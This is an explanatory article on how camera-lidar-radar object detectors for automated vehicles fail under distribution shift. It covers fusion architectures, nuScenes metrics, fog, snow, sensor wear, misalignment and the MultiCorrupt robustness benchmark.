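# How multi-sensor object detection fails when conditions differ from its training data

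## Sensors, detectors and changed conditions

Multi-sensor object detection locates and classifies the objects around a vehicle or robot by combining data from several kinds of sensor, usually cameras, lidar and radar. Automated vehicles use it to keep track of other road users. Waymo's self-driving cars have 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, according to *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

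The detector is a neural network that turns these data into a list of objects. Each entry holds a 3D box (position, size and heading), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train the network on recordings in which people have drawn the correct boxes, adjusting its weights until its boxes come close to theirs. This training does not guarantee accurate detection when conditions differ from those in the recordings, for example in heavier rain, with another country's lorries, or with a lidar mounted half a metre lower. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the data received in use a distribution shift.

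### What each sensor measures

Engineers call each kind of sensor data a modality. A camera records how much light of each colour reaches each pixel, which yields the edges and texture a network needs to distinguish a pedestrian from a post of the same height. The camera does not record distance. A nearby child and an adult further away can cover the same pixels, and any depth a detector derives from a single image is an estimate. Darkness, glare and a wet lens reduce what the camera records.

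Lidar sends out laser light and measures distance, either from the time a pulse takes to come back or by comparing the frequencies of the outgoing and returning light. It produces a cloud of 3D points, each with a position accurate to a few centimetres and a measure of how strong the returning light was. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. It records no colour, its points get sparser with distance, and droplets in the air scatter its light.

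Radar does the same with radio waves, at around 77 GHz in cars, and also measures speed through the Doppler effect. It measures only the speed along the line of sight, so a person walking straight across the road barely registers as moving. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, gives radar a range of 200 to 300 metres and lidar 50 to 150. Radar returns are sparse and imprecise, though, and reveal little about an object's shape. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many radar problems, including ghost targets, which can appear when radio waves bounce off other surfaces on the way.

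Weather affects the three very differently. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the camera poor in both rain and fog, lidar medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. Those are reviewers' grades rather than measurements. For differences between kinds of object there are numbers: Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, with MonoDIS, a camera-only one. PointPillars scored 59.7 out of 100 on pedestrians against 37.0 for MonoDIS. On bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser pulses, it managed 1.1 against 24.5. (Part of the bicycle gap may come from training, since the MonoDIS developers gave rare classes extra weight.)

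### One pedestrian at 40 metres

The counts below are for an adult, 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 40 metres in front of the car that recorded nuScenes. They are calculated from the published sensor specifications.

The front camera spreads 1,600 pixels over 70 degrees, so the pedestrian covers an area about 50 pixels high and 14 wide, or some 700 pixels. The lidar has 32 beams over a vertical range of 40 degrees. At 40 metres, neighbouring beams are 0.9 metres apart, so usually two hit the pedestrian, and each leaves two to four points. The lower figure is based on the average of 34,000 points per nuScenes frame reported in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), and the higher figure is based on the lidar's maximum rate. One rotation therefore puts roughly four to nine points on the pedestrian. The radar may add a few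 returns or none.

Nine points are not much to recognise a person by, so developers usually overlay several rotations. The nuScenes rules allow half a second of past data, or ten rotations. When Caesar and colleagues went from one rotation to ten, the score of PointPillars rose by nearly a third. But overlaying rotations smears the points of anything that moves. Walking pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres per second, so they cover 65 centimetres in that half second, more than a body width.

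BEVFusion, the camera-lidar detector of Liu and colleagues, turns these data into a detection as follows.

1. An image network shrinks each picture and computes a grid of 32 by 88 cells. Every cell holds a set of features, which are numbers that the network has learned to compute because they help with the task. The pedestrian now takes up a patch about three cells high and one wide.
2. For each cell the network predicts how probable each of 118 distances is, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It places a copy of the cell's features at every one of those distances along the camera's line of sight, scaled by the probability. With six cameras this makes about two million points per frame.
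3. The detector divides the ground into squares, for instance 40 centimetres wide, and pools all the camera features that fall into each. This top-down grid is a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map.
4. A second network computes features from the lidar points and flattens them into a BEV map of the same area.
5. The detector stacks the two maps, and a further network mixes neighbouring squares, partly to make up for camera features that landed at the wrong distance.
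6. An output layer produces a heatmap for each class. A peak in the pedestrian heatmap marks the centre of a pedestrian, and the height of the peak serves as the confidence score. Other output layers add size, heading and velocity.

In clear weather the result might be a pedestrian box at 40.1 metres with a confidence of 0.82. (This figure and those for rain are invented, to show the mechanism.)

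In rain, drops on the glass smear some of the 700 pixels and reduce contrast, which weakens the image features. The network had put nearly all its probability within a metre of the right distance, but it may now spread it between 34 and 48 metres, scattering the same features over some 35 squares instead of five. The lidar loses pulses to scattering, so if it had four points on the body, it may keep two. Other pulses bounce off raindrops and add points where there is no object. Sun and colleagues found that a weak return with a stretched-out pulse is a strong sign of such a spurious point, but that weakness alone is not enough to identify one. The heatmap peak falls to 0.35. If the driving software discards everything below 0.4, it gets no pedestrian from this frame. The radar might still pick up an echo, but this detector does not use radar.

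### Early, mid and late fusion

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate, and BEVFusion does it midway through the network. Wei and colleagues write the alternatives as different orders of the same operations. Let D₁ and D₂ be the raw data of two sensors, E the step that computes features, H the step that turns features into detections, and G the merging. The output Z is then:

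- early fusion: Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂)))
- mid fusion: Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂)))
- late fusion: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)))

PointPainting is the usual example of early fusion. It projects each lidar point into the camera image, looks up the class scores an image network gave that pixel, and attaches them to the point. A lidar detector then processes the "painted" points. Some reviewers place the method between early and mid fusion, because class scores are already a kind of feature. Most of the image goes unused. Liu and colleagues report that under 5% of camera features match a lidar point with a 32-beam lidar, and for the pedestrian above, only four to nine of the 700 pixels would match.

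Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the resulting boxes. One such method, CLOCs, pairs 2D boxes from the camera with 3D boxes from the lidar and revises their confidence scores. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists two drawbacks: the result depends heavily on the quality of each single-sensor detector, and the merging step can no longer use finer correspondences between the sensors' data. In rain, for example, the camera detector might give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.30 and the lidar detector 0.25, and each would discard the detection as too weak. The merging step would then have no boxes for the pedestrian, although the two weak signals combined might have been enough for a detection.

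Mid fusion can add up faint signals, and Wei and colleagues describe it as the most widely used approach. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the robustness of five leading detectors, all of which use mid fusion. They fall into two families, and BEVFusion, which uses a shared map, is an example of one.

The other family uses queries. A query is a set of learned numbers tied to a candidate position in 3D space, and it can represent one object. *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the camera and lidar features in their own grids and adds to each feature a code for where in space it could belong. For a pixel, that code covers a line of points at different distances. Over several rounds, the network computes how relevant each feature is to each query and updates the query with a weighted mixture of features from both sensors. Two small output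 networks then convert each query into a class and a box. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) summarizes the design as Z = f(Q, [X_L; X_C]), where Q is the set of queries and the square brackets join the lidar features X_L and camera features X_C into one list.

The two detectors differ in when they fix a distance. BEVFusion has to place the camera features on a ground grid before combining them with the lidar data, so a bad depth estimate puts them in the wrong squares. The Cross Modal Transformer doesn't fix a distance until its queries draw on both sensors. Both still rely on sensor alignment, meaning accurate knowledge of where the sensors sit relative to one another and when each recorded its data.

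Where the queries start also matters. TransFusion, an earlier design, creates them where the lidar features respond strongly, so a pedestrian with hardly any lidar points may never get one. In *Control Your Queries*, Wu, Wang and Rottmann (2026) start a camera-radar detector's queries from three sources: image detections, radar responses and learned positions spread across the scene. They noticed that queries mostly exchanged information with others from the same source, and added a step that forces exchange across sources.

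### Wrong outputs and how tests count them

A detector's output can be wrong in four ways:

- a missed object: a pedestrian is there and the list has no entry for them
- a false detection: the list has an entry where there is nothing, such as a car made of spray
- a wrong class: the box fits, but the label on the pedestrian is "traffic cone"
- a wrong position: the label is right and the box is metres off

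Standard scores count wrong labels and misplaced boxes as misses and false detections. The nuScenes test matches detections to real objects one class at a time, so a pedestrian labelled "traffic cone" counts as a missed pedestrian and a false detection of a cone. If a detector places a pedestrian 43 metres away instead of 40, the detection counts as correct if the test tolerates four metres of error, and as a miss plus a false detection if it tolerates two.

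Researchers mostly run these tests on public datasets, of which three recur. KITTI (2012) comes from Karlsruhe and contains no rain or night driving. It has 7,481 annotated lidar frames for training, according to *CenterNet3D* (2020). nuScenes has 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, with rain in 19.4% of the annotated frames and night in 11.6%. The Waymo Open Dataset of Sun and colleagues has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with data from five lidars and five cameras but no radar.

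The basic score is average precision (AP). For example, suppose a recording contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five pedestrian boxes. The tester sorts the boxes from most to least confident and, after each one, calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four pedestrians found so far).

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
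|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each recall level is the highest reached at that level or any higher one. Sun and colleagues write this as AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr. Here precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range, 0.75 for the next quarter and 0 for the last, because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. AP is therefore 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 68.75.

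AP depends heavily on how the boxes are ordered by confidence. If the false box in third place had come first, at 0.97, AP would drop to 56.25 with the same boxes. Halving every confidence would leave AP unchanged, because the size of the scores does not matter. A high AP is therefore no evidence of confidence calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the detector is right.

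In nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real one on the ground, and the calculation is repeated for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Suppose the box with confidence 0.60 is 1.5 metres off. It fails at 0.5 and 1 metre, where AP falls to 50, and the average over all four limits is 59.4. The official calculation also leaves out the parts of the curve below 10% precision or recall, so its figures would differ a little. Averaging over the ten classes as well gives mean average precision (mAP). KITTI scores are not comparable with nuScenes scores because KITTI uses the overlap between the two boxes, which must be at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians on a scale from 0 to 1. Small objects fail this test more easily, since a modest shift can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap at all.

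The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It takes five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a person is sitting or standing, for example), and combines them with mAP as a fraction between 0 and 1:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

In results from 2019, PointPillars and MonoDIS had almost identical mAP, 30.5 and 30.4, but their NDS was 45.3 and 38.4. MonoDIS, which uses only cameras, misplaced objects by 0.74 metres on average, compared with 0.52 for PointPillars. Its velocity error of 1.55 metres per second also exceeded the cap of 1, so its velocity score was zero. On the validation scenes, BEVFusion reached 68.5 mAP and 71.4 NDS with cameras and lidar in 2022, and the camera-radar detector of Wu and colleagues reached 59.1 mAP and 65.6 NDS in 2026.

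The nuScenes test leaves out annotated objects that have no lidar or radar return, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). If neither sensor gets a return from a pedestrian in heavy rain, the test excludes that pedestrian, and missing them doesn't lower the detector's score.

### Three kinds of distribution shift, and a case outside them

The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the sensor data and y is the correct label. This distribution factors as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) sort distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

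In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The standard example is a detector trained on daytime images and used at night. A pedestrian in a dark image is still a pedestrian, but the network was trained on few or no such images.

In a label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of sensor data for each class, stays the same. For example, a detector trained on motorways might be moved to a street outside a school, where pedestrians look the same but are far more common. The change matters most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose a pedestrian is five times as likely as a post to produce a particular blurry shape. If the training roads had 20 posts for every pedestrian, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, that the shape is a pedestrian. Outside the school, with two posts for every pedestrian, the probability is 5/(5 + 2),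 or 71%. A detector that still uses the motorway proportions will give the shape far too low a pedestrian score.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. For example, annotators may have labelled people on electric scooters as pedestrians in the training data, and the developer may later decide to treat them as cyclists because they move faster. The correct label changes but the images do not, so checking the sensor data alone cannot reveal the shift.

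In practice, these shifts usually occur together. A car that moves to another country encounters vans that look different (covariate shift) and a different share of motorcycles (label shift). A poor score in bad conditions also doesn't prove that a shift has occurred. Caesar and colleagues found that mAP on the night scenes of nuScenes was 36% lower than overall for PointPillars and 55 to 58% lower for two camera detectors. But training and test scenes had the same proportion of night driving, so the drop reflects how hard, and perhaps how rare, night scenes are. In rain, the change ranged from a 10% loss to a 3% gain. This is weak evidence that detectors cope well with falling rain, because the dataset counts a scene as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, whether or not rain is falling.

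Objects of a kind missing from the training labels fit none of the three definitions. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, but their formula does not really cover it, because it requires p(x|y) to stay as it was in training, and a class with no training examples has no earlier p(x|y) to compare with. The detector also has no label to output for the new class. In nuScenes, annotators marked 23 kinds of object, but the detection test uses ten classes and leaves out animals, debris, pushchairs, wheelchairs and ambulances, among others. A detector trained for the test can label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian or a bicycle, or output nothing, and the score does not count a missed wheelchair.

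### Operational design domain, faults and functional insufficiencies

Developers specify the roads, weather, speeds and light in which a system is meant to work, which together are called its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues write that no one can assume the safety guarantees hold outside this domain.

The domain is a written specification, and the training data are whatever the developers managed to collect, so the two never match exactly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for Europe. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside the domain. It may also fail on two kinds of sign inside the domain: rare signs that the network can't learn from a handful of images, and signs that appear in many images but go unlearned because of how the developers set up the training. Similarly, a domain that includes "rain" covers the pedestrian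 at 40 metres in a cloudburst, even if every rainy frame in the training data shows drizzle.

When a detector fails, safety engineers ask whether something broke, and Possenti and colleagues describe how two standards separate faults from functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, such as a cracked lens or a laser diode that has lost power. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a system that works as its designers intended. Much of the perception literature, including their paper, also uses "fault" loosely for the effects of weather. The detector receives degraded data in both cases, and a blurred image is a covariate shift whether a damaged lens or a film of water caused it. The remedies differ because a hardware self-test can in principle find the weak diode, but a working lidar that returns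 two points from a pedestrian instead of four will pass the same test.

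## Sensor degradation from weather, wear, misalignment and delay

Engineers cannot always tell from degraded data what went wrong. Possenti and colleagues sort degraded camera, lidar and radar data by root cause into five categories: hardware, environment, alignment (which they call "calibration"), software, and combinations of these. Their taxonomy does not cover what happens after the data leave the sensor, so in the examples below, one per category, the last step from damaged data to wrong detection is inferred from how detectors such as BEVFusion work.

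- Hardware: a lidar's laser diode ages and emits less light. Distant and dark surfaces send back too little to register, so the point cloud thins out from its far edge inwards. A pedestrian at 40 metres who used to get four points gets one, and the detector misses them.
- Environment: mud sticks to the lidar's window and leaves an empty wedge in the point cloud. A cyclist inside the wedge appears only in the camera image, so the detector has to estimate the distance and may place the box metres off.
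- Alignment: vibration loosens a bracket and a camera turns slightly. The image and the point cloud both look normal, but the camera features land in the wrong squares of the BEV map, and one car may produce two boxes.
- Software: a camera driver crashes and the computer keeps receiving the last good image. A car that has since driven off still contributes features, so the detector may report a car on an empty road.
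- Combination: a crack lets moisture into a lens, and condensation forms and clears with the temperature. Light scatters at the crack in a pattern that keeps changing, and a pedestrian with a smeared outline may get the label "post" in some frames.

The same phenomenon can fall into two fault categories if it affects a sensor in two ways. Heat, for example, causes a hardware fault when it deforms a radar's packaging and an alignment fault when it makes the radar's angle readings drift. Possenti and colleagues count a late or wrongly timestamped image as a software fault, although its effect on fused data resembles misalignment.

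The researchers made the combinations by pairing single faults on paper, without using recorded incidents, and their taxonomy contains no frequencies. They published a toolkit of 94 routines that apply the faults to recorded data at four severities. Most of the severity settings are rules of thumb that they have yet to compare with worn sensors or real storms. They therefore advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

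### Fog and snow

Fog weakens a lidar's light on the way out and on the way back. If σ is the rate of loss per metre, the share of light that survives the round trip to an object at distance r is exp(−2σr). Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which a dark object's contrast with its background falls to 2%, so exp(−σV) = 0.02 and V = 3.912/σ. Possenti and colleagues use both formulas to set the severity of simulated fog.

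The table applies them to a pedestrian at 40 metres. The camera column uses exp(−σr) because light from the pedestrian crosses the fog only once.

| Visibility | Laser light that survives the round trip | Contrast left in the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 35% | 59% |
| 150 m | 12% | 35% |
| 50 m | 0.2% | 4% |

These losses add to the normal weakening with distance. The return from a large surface falls with the square of the distance, so when visibility is 50 metres, a lidar that reaches 100 metres in clear air would reach about 20 metres, and one that reaches 120 metres would reach about 22. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, used a test car with lidars of those two clear-air ranges. In a fog chamber, they found that visibility below 50 metres limited lidar to 25 metres. The simple formula's estimates are close to this, perhaps by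 luck, as Possenti and colleagues warn that it does not model a lidar's detection range.

Fog also adds points to a lidar scan, because droplets reflect some of each pulse back to the sensor. The nearest droplets return the most light, so a lidar that records only the strongest return may record a droplet three metres away and miss the car behind it. The detector then receives a cluster of points around its own vehicle and almost none farther out, which can cause false detections nearby and missed objects farther away.

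Radar passes through the same fog with little loss because waves scatter weakly from particles much smaller than their wavelength. At 77 GHz, radar's wavelength is about 4 millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet. But the radar Bijelic and colleagues mounted on their car could only distinguish directions at least 1 degree apart. At 50 metres, that is nearly a metre, too coarse to separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

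A snowflake is large enough to return a laser pulse on its own, so falling snow shows up as isolated points in mid-air. nuScenes detectors usually overlay ten rotations, which combines the flakes from all ten. Snow on the sensor can be worse than snow in the air. *K-Radar* (2022), which introduced a driving dataset with radar recordings in bad weather, reports that sleet froze into a layer of frost on the front of the lidar. In heavy snow (more than 1 centimetre per hour), a lot of snow had built up there after five minutes of driving. Some objects ahead lost all their lidar points. Light snow left little or nothing on the sensor.

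### Lenses, radar covers and false echoes

A low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, so that they output the same white regardless of what is there. Reflections inside the lens also spread the light to other pixels. A pedestrian in front of the sun then has no edges in the image, and later processing cannot restore them. A drop on the lens bends the light from part of the scene and, because the drop is far out of focus, blurs that part of the image. The drop stays in the same place in the image as the scene moves, so it can blur the same direction for minutes.

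Water or dirt on a radar's cover weakens the signal twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. Suppose a film halves the power on each pass, which leaves a quarter. The echo from a small target falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar's range shrinks to the fourth root of a quarter, or 71%. A motorcycle that the radar used to pick up at 200 metres would now appear at 141. (The halving is an assumed figure, chosen for the arithmetic.)

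Reflections can make a radar detect a ghost target, whose position follows from simple geometry. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and a steel barrier runs along the road 4 metres to one side. Some of the radar waves bounce off the barrier to the car and return the same way. The radar's software treats every path as straight, so it places this echo at the car's mirror image, 8 metres to the side and √(30² + 8²), or about 31, metres away. The ghost moves whenever the car does, so a filter that discards stationary echoes will keep it. If the detector accepts the ghost, it reports a nonexistent vehicle behind the barrier.

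### Wear and thinner point clouds

Wear in a lidar's rotating parts reduces its scan rate, field of view and resolution, and an ageing light sensor both loses returns and adds spurious ones. The effect depends on how many points an object had to begin with. *DepthFusion* (Ji, Yang and Zhang, 2025) counted the lidar points on annotated objects in a small sample of nuScenes. Objects within 10 metres had 163.7 points on average, and those between 30 and 50 metres had fewer than one. Losing half the points can therefore leave a distant car with none, while hardly affecting a nearby one.

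The effect of losing lidar points also depends on which points are lost. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues, 2023) tested two detectors on nuScenes with half of the lidar data removed, either as random points or as 16 of the 32 beams. The detectors were TransFusion and Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion, which is separate from the BEVFusion by Liu and colleagues. Random loss lowered mAP by 5.2% for Liang's detector and 8.7% for TransFusion, while losing half the beams lowered it by 12.0% and 28.1%.

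This may be because removing every other beam widens the gap between beams at 40 metres from 0.9 to 1.8 metres, so at most one beam hits a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, and sometimes none does. Overlaying earlier rotations helps little when the car and the pedestrian are standing still, because the same beams are missing from every rotation.

### One degree and a tenth of a second

If the camera turns 1 degree to the side (a yaw error) and the detector still uses the old angle, it misplaces an object at distance r by r × sin 1°. The error is 0.17 metres for an object 10 metres away and 0.87 metres for one 50 metres away.

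In a BEV map with 40-centimetre squares, a 1-degree yaw error puts the camera features of an object 50 metres away about two squares to one side of its lidar features. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the two sets of features still overlap by about half the car's width. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, they don't overlap at all. The detector then receives lidar features with no matching camera features and, two squares away, camera features where the lidar map shows empty ground. It may output one weak peak, two weak peaks or a peak in between. BEVFusion mixes neighbouring squares, which can correct part of the misalignment, but this mainly addresses depth errors along the camera's line of sight, and a yaw error moves features sideways. The camera is normally most precise in the sideways direction, where 1 degree covers 23 pixels on the nuScenes front camera.

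A delay displaces an object by its relative speed multiplied by the length of the delay. If the camera image is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar data and a car is closing at 20 metres per second, the image shows the car 2 metres further away than the lidar does, so its camera features land five grid squares beyond its lidar features. The error does not grow with distance, but it differs between objects. With the same delay, a car ahead travelling at the same speed as the sensing vehicle is not displaced, and a pedestrian walking past a stationary vehicle shifts by only 13 centimetres.

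If the timestamps are correct, software can compensate for the vehicle's own movement, which corrects the positions of buildings and parked cars. It can correct the positions of other traffic only if it knows how that traffic moves. If the timestamps are wrong, even parked cars appear in the wrong place. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues delays camera and lidar data by up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres.

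A yaw error can also affect both sensors, for example if they share a roof rack that has slipped. The two maps then agree, and the detector places a high-confidence box 0.87 metres to the side of the car. On nuScenes, this box would still count as correct at three of the four distance limits.

Kårefjärds and colleagues measured how misalignment affects detection by adding random errors to the assumed positions and angles of the nuScenes cameras. They compared several ways of merging camera and lidar features. The method from Liang's detector scored highest on aligned data, at 57.2 mAP. Rotations of up to 1 degree around each axis reduced this to 54.5, and rotations of up to 3 degrees reduced it to 46.4. Shifts of up to 10 centimetres reduced it by only one point.

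Their own merging method did slightly worse than Liang's under rotation, scoring 53.5 and 44.1. When they added small misalignments to the last round of its training, the scores rose to 55.9 and 49.4. The change in training seems to have mattered more than the change in design, but they did not retrain Liang's method the same way, so the results do not cleanly separate the two effects.

### MultiCorrupt

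Those experiments dealt with a few kinds of damage at a time. For MultiCorrupt, Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten corruptions, each at three severities, to the nuScenes validation scenes and ran five camera-lidar detectors on the results without retraining them. They summarise each result as a resistance score, the NDS on corrupted data divided by the NDS on clean data, averaged over the three severities:

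RA = 1/3 × Σ (NDS at severity s / NDS on clean data)

A score of 1 means no loss. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reruns BEVFusion on half of the corruptions and lists its NDS at each severity. In fog, NDS fell from 70.3 on clean data to 64.8 at 300 metres' visibility, 59.8 at 150 and 34.5 at 50. Dividing each by the clean NDS gives 0.92, 0.85 and 0.49, which average 0.75. Most of the loss comes between 150 and 50 metres' visibility, where the laser light returning from 40 metres drops from 12% to 0.2%.

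The table gives the 2024 resistance scores. CMT is the Cross Modal Transformer.

| Corruption | Mildest to most severe | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 16 to 4 left of 32 | 0.786 | 0.689 | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Fewer lidar points | 70% to 90% removed | 0.925 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.882 |
| Fog | 300 to 50 m visibility | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.583 |
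| Snow | 5 to 70 mm per hour | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Motion blur | jitter of 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.866 | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| Spatial misalignment | 1° in 20% of data to 3° in 60% | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Frozen frames | 20% to 60% of data | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| Missing camera images | 20% to 60% dropped | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.842 |
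| Darkness | noise setting 25 to 5 | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.929 |
| Excess brightness | 0.5 to 0.7 added | 0.937 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.969 |
| Mean | | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.795 |

Most of these detectors perform only slightly worse when only the camera images are degraded, but all of them perform much worse when lidar beams are lost. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to their designs.

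DeepInteraction lets camera and lidar features influence each other early and with equal weight, so noise in either set of features spreads to the other. Its score of 0.583 in fog, which degrades both sensors at once, is the lowest in the table. TransFusion, whose queries start from the lidar features alone, comes last when lidar beams or points are reduced and when the sensors are spatially misaligned. Its reliance on lidar also explains why it comes first when the camera input is degraded.

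They attribute BEVFusion's poor performance to its early use of fixed projection formulas, which assume perfect alignment. The table supports this only in part, since TransFusion does worse on spatial misalignment and SparseFusion does only slightly better.

SparseFusion runs nearly separate camera and lidar branches and exchanges little between them, which limits the damage from a degraded sensor. CMT gives both sensors equal weight, as DeepInteraction does, but keeps their features apart until the queries draw on them. Its developers also trained it with one sensor's data randomly missing. Either the separation or the training could explain its lead. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test the two separately, and they say the effect of the training needs more analysis. CMT still comes last on excess brightness.

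Severity settings also have to be compared with care across studies. In the MultiCorrupt rerun by Essl and colleagues, the mildest spatial misalignment, a 1-degree rotation in a fifth of the data, cut BEVFusion's NDS by 17%. Kårefjärds and colleagues measured a loss of 8% for Liang's method, with rotations of up to 1 degree throughout the data. The two studies tested different detectors and also misaligned the sensors differently. MultiCorrupt shifts the sensors as well as rotating them, while Kårefjärds and colleagues altered only the camera positions, which left the lidar points correctly placed.

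Essl and colleagues then tried to make BEVFusion more robust. They averaged the two maps instead of stacking them, and trained the later layers on a mixture of fused, lidar-only and camera-only data. On five corruptions (fewer beams, fog, motion blur and the two kinds of misalignment), they report a mean resistance of 0.768, compared with 0.749 for BEVFusion and 0.766 for UniBEV, an earlier design. These means are lower than the 2024 ones because the five corruptions exclude the camera corruptions that reduce performance only slightly.

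The improvement is smaller than the resistance scores suggest. Averaged over the 15 corrupted conditions, NDS rose only from 52.7 to 53.2. Clean NDS fell from 70.3 to 69.7, which also raises resistance because resistance is corrupted NDS divided by clean NDS. Calculated from the results table in Essl and colleagues, the resistance of their method is in fact 0.763. UniBEV is a clearer example of the problem, with a higher resistance than BEVFusion but a lower average score on corrupted data, at 52.5. When choosing a detector for a car that will drive in fog, the score in fog is more useful than the resistance.

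### Recordings from real bad weather

MultiCorrupt simulates its weather, so its results may not predict how much accuracy detectors lose in real weather. Real recordings are scarce because such weather is rare. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.01% of typical North American driving takes place in thick fog. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive a million hours to record 100 hours of it.

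"Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog" describes a dataset recorded in February and December 2019 on a 10,000-kilometre drive in search of bad weather through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. Roughly every hundredth of the 1.4 million recorded frames was annotated, giving about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog (defined as visibility below 100 metres). The car carried cameras, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which emits a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay, so that reflections from nearby droplets arrive too early to register.

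That was too little bad weather to train on, so Bijelic and colleagues trained their fusion network on clear data only and kept the rest for testing. The network computes the entropy of each sensor's data, a measure of how much they vary, and uses it to control how features pass between sensors. An image patch that fog has turned uniformly grey has low entropy and should count for less. They report that the network beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8% AP on hard cases, in clear weather as well as in fog and snow. They also found that methods that process each sensor separately before fusing can do worse than a single sensor when weather degrades one sensor more than another.

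The radar in that study scanned a flat plane and gave no height, so the network repeated each radar reading from the top of the image to the bottom. The K-Radar dataset uses 4D radar, a newer type that measures the strength of the echo by distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and speed. *Enhanced K-Radar* (2023) reports that the dataset has 35,000 frames, recorded on roads from alleyways to motorways and in fog, rain and snow. In some frames, frost or snow on the sensor had removed every lidar point from a car ahead, but the radar still recorded the scene. Developers can use such frames to train and test detectors that work without lidar when weather disables it.

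### Is a clean lidar in dense fog faulty?

A new lidar with a clean window reaches about 20 metres in fog, compared with the 100 metres listed on its data sheet. By the standards that Possenti and colleagues follow, the lidar has no fault, because it sends out its pulses and times the echoes correctly, and the droplet it records at three metres is really there. They class fog as an external condition, so the loss of range is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, whereas worn parts, slipped brackets and crashed software drivers fall under ISO 26262.

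Whether this lidar is adequate depends on the operational design domain. If the domain includes fog with 50 metres' visibility, the developer has chosen a sensor that cannot cover it, and replacing the unit with an identical one will not help. If the domain excludes such fog, the lidar is adequate, but the vehicle has to detect that it has left the domain.

A practical test of whether fog or an ageing diode has shortened a lidar's range is to drive out of the fog, since the range recovers if fog was the cause but not if the diode was. The two are harder to tell apart inside the fog. At 150 metres' visibility, the return from a pedestrian at 40 metres has 12% of its clear-air strength, the same as if the diode had lost 88% of its power. Returns from other distances could distinguish them, because the return from an object at 10 metres would have 59% of its clear-air strength in that fog but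 still only 12% with the weakened diode.

The driving test does not work for frost, because the layer that K-Radar describes stays on the lidar after the sleet has stopped. Possenti and colleagues classify ice and dirt on the sensor window as environmental, although cleaning or heating the window is a matter of equipment and maintenance.

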